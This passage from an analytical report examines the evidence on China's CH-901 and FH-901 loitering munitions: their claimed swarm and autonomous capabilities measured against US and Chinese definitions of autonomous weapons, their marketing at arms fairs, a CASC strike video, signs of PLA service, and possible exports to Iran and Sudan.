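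The evidence linking CASC's own weapons to swarms is weaker. Watts and Bode mention a 12-tube launcher for the CH-901 at the 2018 Zhuhai airshow, but such a launcher shows only that a crew can fire many drones quickly. Defense Update writes that the FH-901 was depicted as a swarming weapon in 2021 and that China plans to use it in swarm attacks, but it cites CETC's video as support. Zhang and colleagues name the CM and Feidao series as Chinese examples of munitions for swarm launch, but not the CH-901 or FH-901.

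### Release from the FH-97

Feihong designed the jet-powered FH-97 to fly with crewed combat aircraft, scout ahead of them and attack air defences. If it released FH-901s on the way, they could reach targets much farther away than those a soldier could reach by launching one from a tube on the ground.

Reports of pairing the FH-97 with the FH-901 go back to 2021, but they describe a plan. In 2022, Janes cited a Global Times statement that a larger drone can launch the FH-901, but named no test. The successor FH-97A existed only as a mock-up when Altair reported on it that November. At the 2025 IDEX fair, Shephard Media saw the FH-901 next to the FH-97 and another Feihong drone, the FH-95, and cited earlier reports of plans to arm both with the FH-901. The US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM, 2025) still called the FH-97 a prototype in December 2025. None of these accounts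 describes an FH-97 releasing an FH-901 in flight.

Releasing an FH-901 from an FH-97 looks feasible. CETC's helicopters launched similar drones in 2020, although helicopters can fly slowly or hover, unlike a jet. Control is harder, because the FH-901's datalink reaches 15 km and the operator of an FH-97 may be hundreds of kilometres away. Someone in a nearby aircraft could take over, or the FH-97 could relay the video, which would add to the delay that already makes a dive hard to stop. Otherwise the FH-901 would have to fly to coordinates a person had entered beforehand, or find a target by itself. Feihong hasn't made clear in its published plans which of these it intends.

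### Two official definitions

*"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) compares how the United States and China define autonomous weapons. The American definition, in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. A weapon with such a mode meets the definition even if troops never switch it on.

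Israel's Harpy is widely thought to meet this definition, because a person sends it to an area and the weapon picks which radar to destroy. The FH-901 does not meet it if the operator has to mark the target first, because a person has then made the selection, even if the drone tracks the target and steers automatically. An attack on coordinates entered before launch would not meet it either, for the same reason.

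If the Chinese reports of autonomous attacks by the CH-901 are strictly accurate, it would be an autonomous weapon under the directive, but the reports lack the technical details needed to support that conclusion. Kania warns that an outsider can't readily judge a weapon's autonomy from its appearance, and a software update could add target selection without changing anything visible. So far, nobody has shown either weapon to be autonomous in the American sense.

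China's definition is much narrower. In April 2018 its delegation told a United Nations expert group that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and gave five characteristics of the weapons it meant.

| Characteristic | Meaning | CH-901 and FH-901 |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | the weapon can kill | met, when armed |
| Autonomy | no human intervention or control during the entire task | not met in the known way of using them, with live video and an operator |
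| Impossibility of termination | nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | no evidence for it; abort function unconfirmed |
| Indiscriminate effect | the weapon acts regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | no evidence for it; the camera is there to hit a particular target |
| Evolution | the weapon learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations | no known claim |

If a weapon must have all five characteristics, both drones fall well outside the definition. A future FH-901 that searched for tanks and attacked them without human approval would also fall outside it if its operator could recall it or if it did not keep learning in the field. The American directive would class that weapon as autonomous.

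Kania criticises the Chinese definition because it leaves out the weapons that armed forces are developing. No military seems to want a weapon that it can't stop, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate ones. In 2011 the PLA's dictionary had a broader term, "AI weapon", for a weapon that uses artificial intelligence to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. In 2020 Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met that definition.

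## Marketing, military users and foreign buyers

CASC's trading company, ALIT, has offered the CH-901 or the FH-901 at arms fairs in Jordan, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, but none of the reports on those fairs names a buyer. There is better evidence that China's armed forces, the PLA, use the CH-901. They probably had it by 2017, though there is no reliable public figure for how many.

### The sales pitch at three arms fairs

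ALIT brought the CH-901 to SOFEX, a special operations fair in Amman, in May 2018. According to Army Recognition, the drone could scout or attack specific targets, and special forces could use it in counter-terrorism operations. The drone suited the fair's audience because small teams far from friendly artillery need weapons they can carry.

Defense News' *What stood out at the special ops expo in Jordan* (2018) describes a Chinese pavilion of just two booths, which King Abdullah II toured. A CH-4 from Jordan's own air force, much larger than the CH-901, was the Chinese aircraft that attracted attention. AIN's *Jordan displays new upgraded aircraft SOFEX show* (2018) explains that Jordan, Egypt, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had bought the CH-4B mainly because the United States restricted sales of armed drones in the region. Jordan was also talking to CASC and ALIT about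 the bigger CH-5. ALIT was therefore showing the CH-901 to an existing customer, but neither article mentions a Jordanian order for it.

At Defense and Security 2022 in Bangkok, ALIT marketed the FH-901 and the lighter FH-901A for counterinsurgency and special operations, according to Defense Update. Thailand was a plausible customer, since China supplied 49% of its major arms imports in 2021–25, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) fact sheet by George, Djokic and colleagues (2026).

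At IDEX in Abu Dhabi in February 2025, ALIT placed both versions of the FH-901 beside the larger Feihong drones that are reportedly meant to carry them. Shephard Media's reporter thought the arrangement was deliberate, though the article doesn't report a stated role. Customers could now see the FH-901 as a munition for larger drones as well as an infantry weapon.

The FH-901 also had Chinese competitors in Abu Dhabi. Norinco, another state-owned arms maker, showed the similar tube-launched FL-60A, and COBTec showed the H13 and the 130 kg Sunflower 200. Shephard Media estimates that the world market for loitering munitions grew from $817 million in 2022 to $1.8 billion in 2024. It expects Chinese models to appeal to African and Asian armies because they cost less than European and American ones. That is likely, but the article gives no price for the FH-901 or any of its rivals.

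### The tank strike video

On 8 September 2022 CASC showed a promotional video at a forum on unmanned equipment in Beijing. *China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation unveils FH-901 equivalent to US Switchblade* (Fan and Liu, 2022), a Global Times article that Army Recognition reprinted, describes live firing by the CH-4 and CH-5, the launch of an FH-901, and a drone destroying a tank by hitting it from above. Fan and Liu, though they report for a state newspaper, write only that the attacking drone "appears to be" an FH-901. Majumdar, who covered the video for Janes, relied on Global Times and could not reach CASC for details.

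The American military site SOFREP, in *Watch China's Switchblade suicide drone smash tanks to smithereens*, describes a video that shows two soldiers setting up the weapon, then cuts to the tank. It notes that the sequence may have been edited together and may not show a single attack. The launch and the impact could come from different days and different drones. The cut also leaves out the flight, so a viewer can't tell how far away the tank was, whether the soldiers knew its position beforehand, or how long the search took.

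The explosion is also weak evidence of the warhead's power. Small shaped charges usually wreck a tank by igniting its fuel or ammunition, and tanks on firing ranges seldom contain much of either. CASC may have put something in the target to make the explosion look more impressive, or the FH-901 may have carried a blast warhead. The video does support the conclusion that CASC could launch the weapon from a tube and that a CASC drone of some kind could dive onto the top of a tank.

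### How close the FH-901 is to a Switchblade

Fan and Liu attribute the comparison with the American Switchblade to unnamed "observers". The two weapons share a basic design, but the Switchblade comes in two very different sizes, and the FH-901 falls between them.

At 9 kg, the FH-901 weighs more than three times as much as the Switchblade 300, and its warhead is about 11 times as heavy. SOFREP lists the larger Switchblade 600 at 54.5 pounds (24.7 kg), a figure that may include the launch tube, and gives it a range of 35 miles (56 km), nearly four times the reach of the FH-901's datalink. The Chinese weapons are lighter only than the 600, although SOFREP concludes that they have the advantage in weight. The 3.5 kg FH-901A is the closest match for the Switchblade 300.

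The comparison with the Switchblade can also make the FH-901 look more proven than it is. EurAsian Times reports that American troops used the Switchblade 300 against the Taliban and that the United States later sent Switchblades to Ukraine. The only strike these articles attribute to the FH-901 is the one in CASC's video.

### Parades, disaster relief and "user feedback"

SOFREP also cites CASC's claim that the FH-901 took part in parades, exercises, border operations and "anti-terrorism operations at home and abroad", and played vital roles in disaster relief. SOFREP adds that the weapon had reportedly been cleared for export "with excellent user feedback".

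These claims almost certainly concern CASC's drones in general. Looking for survivors or relaying phone calls after an earthquake is a job for a reusable drone, and a munition that destroys itself on impact would be of little use. EurAsian Times describes CASC's press release differently, reporting that the company had exported its CH and FH series to several countries since 2004 and had gathered a lot of data from their use. Those exports must have started with other models, since the earliest sign of the CH-901 is from 2012. The reprint of Fan and Liu's article contains no claim of combat use or customer praise for the FH-901.

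CASC's list does not show whether the FH-901 appeared in any of the exercises or parades on it. It also does not show that any foreign customer had used the weapon or was pleased with it. SOFREP is probably right that the FH-901 had been cleared for export, because ALIT had offered it in Bangkok less than two weeks earlier.

### The CH-1B and CH-1C at Zhuhai in 2026

The 16th Zhuhai airshow, which runs from 7 to 13 December 2026, has two new low-cost Caihong drones on its programme, the CH-1B and the CH-1C. Deng (2026) writes in *China’s CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* that the developers designed both for mass production and gave the CH-1B long endurance and the CH-1C more speed. A short Beijing News (新京报) item, *彩虹家族亮相珠海航展！彩虹-9、彩虹-1B/C高低搭配* (2026), cites the designer Zhang Yantai, who presented the fast CH-1C and the slow CH-1B as a pair.

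Neither article gives a weight, wingspan, payload or price, or makes clear whether the drones are reusable. Armies want cheap, mass-produced drones for one-way attacks, scouting and use as decoys. It is too early to call either drone a successor to the CH-901, or even to assume that it is small.

The early reports from the show don't name the CH-901 or a direct relative of it. Deng's highlights include eight Caihong aircraft, and the smallest with a published size has a wingspan of eight metres. *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026) focuses on the large CH-7 and CH-9 and doesn't name any model of loitering munition. Articles of this kind focus on big aircraft, so CASC may well have a 9 kg munition on its stand.

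Feihong brought a real FH-97A to Zhuhai for the first time, four years after it showed a mock-up with an FH-901 among its weapons. *第十六届中国航展明日开幕 多款国产先进无人机集中亮相* (吴, 符 and 杨, 2026), a report for China's state broadcaster, cites Li Bo of CASC as saying the aircraft can carry air-to-air missiles and air-to-ground bombs in an internal bay. Li did not mention loitering munitions. Feihong may have dropped the plan to arm the aircraft with the FH-901, or Li may have named only the main weapons.

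CAAA's side of the company has worked on at least one other loitering munition. Kadidal and Udoshi (2023) report that Aerospace CH UAV, a subsidiary of CASC's 11th Academy, announced a "super long-range" model in July 2023. The company was basing it on its AR series of air-to-ground missiles, so it would be a different kind of weapon from the propeller-driven CH-901. Nothing published about the CH-1B or CH-1C connects them to that project.

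### Evidence of service in the PLA

The best evidence that the PLA uses the CH-901 is a 2017 exhibit at the Military Museum of the Chinese People's Revolution in Beijing. As part of a celebration of the PLA, the museum displayed a four-wheel-drive armoured vehicle with a pop-up hatch. The hatch held eight tubes that launch CH-901s with compressed gas, and four smaller tubes for a little reconnaissance drone. Lin and Singer call the exhibit official confirmation that the CH-901 is in Chinese service.

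That is a reasonable inference, but "confirmation" is too strong. The PLA runs the museum and is unlikely to celebrate itself with a weapon it had rejected. Someone had also fitted the launcher into an armoured vehicle and added a scout drone to find targets for it, which suggests a military requirement and not just an export sample. However, an army can exhibit equipment it has only tried out. Lin and Singer don't name any unit that had the vehicle. They expect it to go to special operations, amphibious or airborne troops, who can't always count on artillery or air support.

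In *China's UAS Revolution Advances From Prototype to Practical Application*, which the US Army's Transformation and Training Command published in December 2025, Wood and Kite write that long-range drones could pass the positions of Taiwanese radars and artillery to "truck-launched one-way drones like the CH-901". They add that a Mavic 3T, a small camera drone from the Chinese company DJI, could do the same at short range.

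Wood and Kite write about what the PLA could do with the CH-901. They give no number of CH-901s and name no unit or exercise that has used them, although they name a recent exercise and a reported regiment for the much larger TB-001 drone. Their two sources for the CH-901's warheads are a website whose address advertises the drone's price, its manufacturer and a "procurement portal", and a 2024 report on drone warfare over Taiwan from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Even if the sales website describes the CH-901 correctly, it isn't evidence that the PLA has bought any.

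Distance is also a problem for the Taiwan scenario. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and even the FH-901, whose stated figures are generally better documented, flies about 100 km and has a 15 km datalink. Trucks on the Chinese mainland could threaten Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island a few kilometres off the coast. To hit radars on Taiwan itself, the PLA would have to land the trucks first or release the munitions from aircraft. Landing the trucks would fit Lin and Singer's expectation that landing forces would get the launcher.

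### What CAAA's export figures count

CAAA's published export figures cover larger drones and don't show sales of the CH-901. In the 2025 interview by Zhao, the CAAA executive Wang Zhaokui said the academy had sold more than 200 "midsize and large combat drones" to over ten nations since 2003, including more than 100 CH-4s. He put the drones' combat record at nearly 12,000 sorties and nearly 70,000 flying hours, with more than 2,000 munitions fired and a 98.2% hit rate.

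The sales count leaves out small drones by definition, and the flying hours clearly describe larger aircraft too. They work out at almost six hours per sortie:

70,000 hours ÷ 12,000 sorties ≈ 5.8 hours

The highest figure for the CH-901's endurance is two hours. The hit rate must refer mainly to missiles and bombs that larger drones released, so it does not measure the CH-901's accuracy.

Wang's figure of about $2 billion in earnings could include sales of the CH-901, because he attributed it to "our drones" without limiting it to the larger ones. But such sales would be a very small part of the total. SOFREP reports an American order for 300 Switchblade 300s at $17.8 million, or roughly $59,000 each. At that price, 1,000 CH-901s would bring in $59 million, about 3% of $2 billion.

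Wang said that most recent orders came from repeat customers and that one country had bought four times. If CASC has exported the CH-901, armies that already fly its larger drones are the most likely buyers, because they have dealt with the company before. Countries such as Jordan and Iraq are therefore the first places to look, but this is not evidence that they have the weapon.

### Reports from Iran and Sudan

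In early 2026, Middle East Eye's *China has sent attack drones to Iran* cited three unnamed officials on Chinese arms deliveries to Iran. One Arab official described "small" offensive systems, and a second confirmed that China had delivered offensive weapons. Only the third, a regional intelligence official, said the weapons were loitering munitions. The article gives no model, maker or quantity, and includes no comment from China. The two Arab officials said China had told their governments about the deliveries in general terms.

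The report may be accurate but unrelated to CASC, since the H13 and the FL-60A would also fit the description of small loitering munitions. Middle East Eye mentions an earlier Reuters report of Chinese kamikaze drones in Sudan, also without naming the model.

SIPRI's arms transfers database covers only what the institute defines as major arms, so it may not record a sale of the CH-901. SIPRI has long set a minimum loaded weight of 20 kg for unmanned aircraft, which would exclude the 9 kg CH-901. But it also counts guided missiles, including portable ones, so the CH-901 could qualify if SIPRI treated it as a missile. The absence of an entry would therefore be weak evidence that no sale took place.

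George and colleagues use the database to show that China supplied major arms to 47 states in 2021–25 and that Pakistan received 61% of the total. Their fact sheet breaks these exports down by country, not by model, so it can't be used to identify CH-901 customers. They warn that secrecy makes it hard to track weapons going into wars, especially in Africa. They list five known suppliers of drones, armoured vehicles and transport aircraft to the Sudanese armed forces, and China isn't one of them. This doesn't contradict the Reuters report, because small munitions could fall outside SIPRI's definition of major arms or reach Sudan through another country.

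Trade statistics can't identify users of the CH-901 or the FH-901. A battlefield photograph could, but only if it showed a legible label or serial number. A contract that names either weapon would also show that a foreign army has it.
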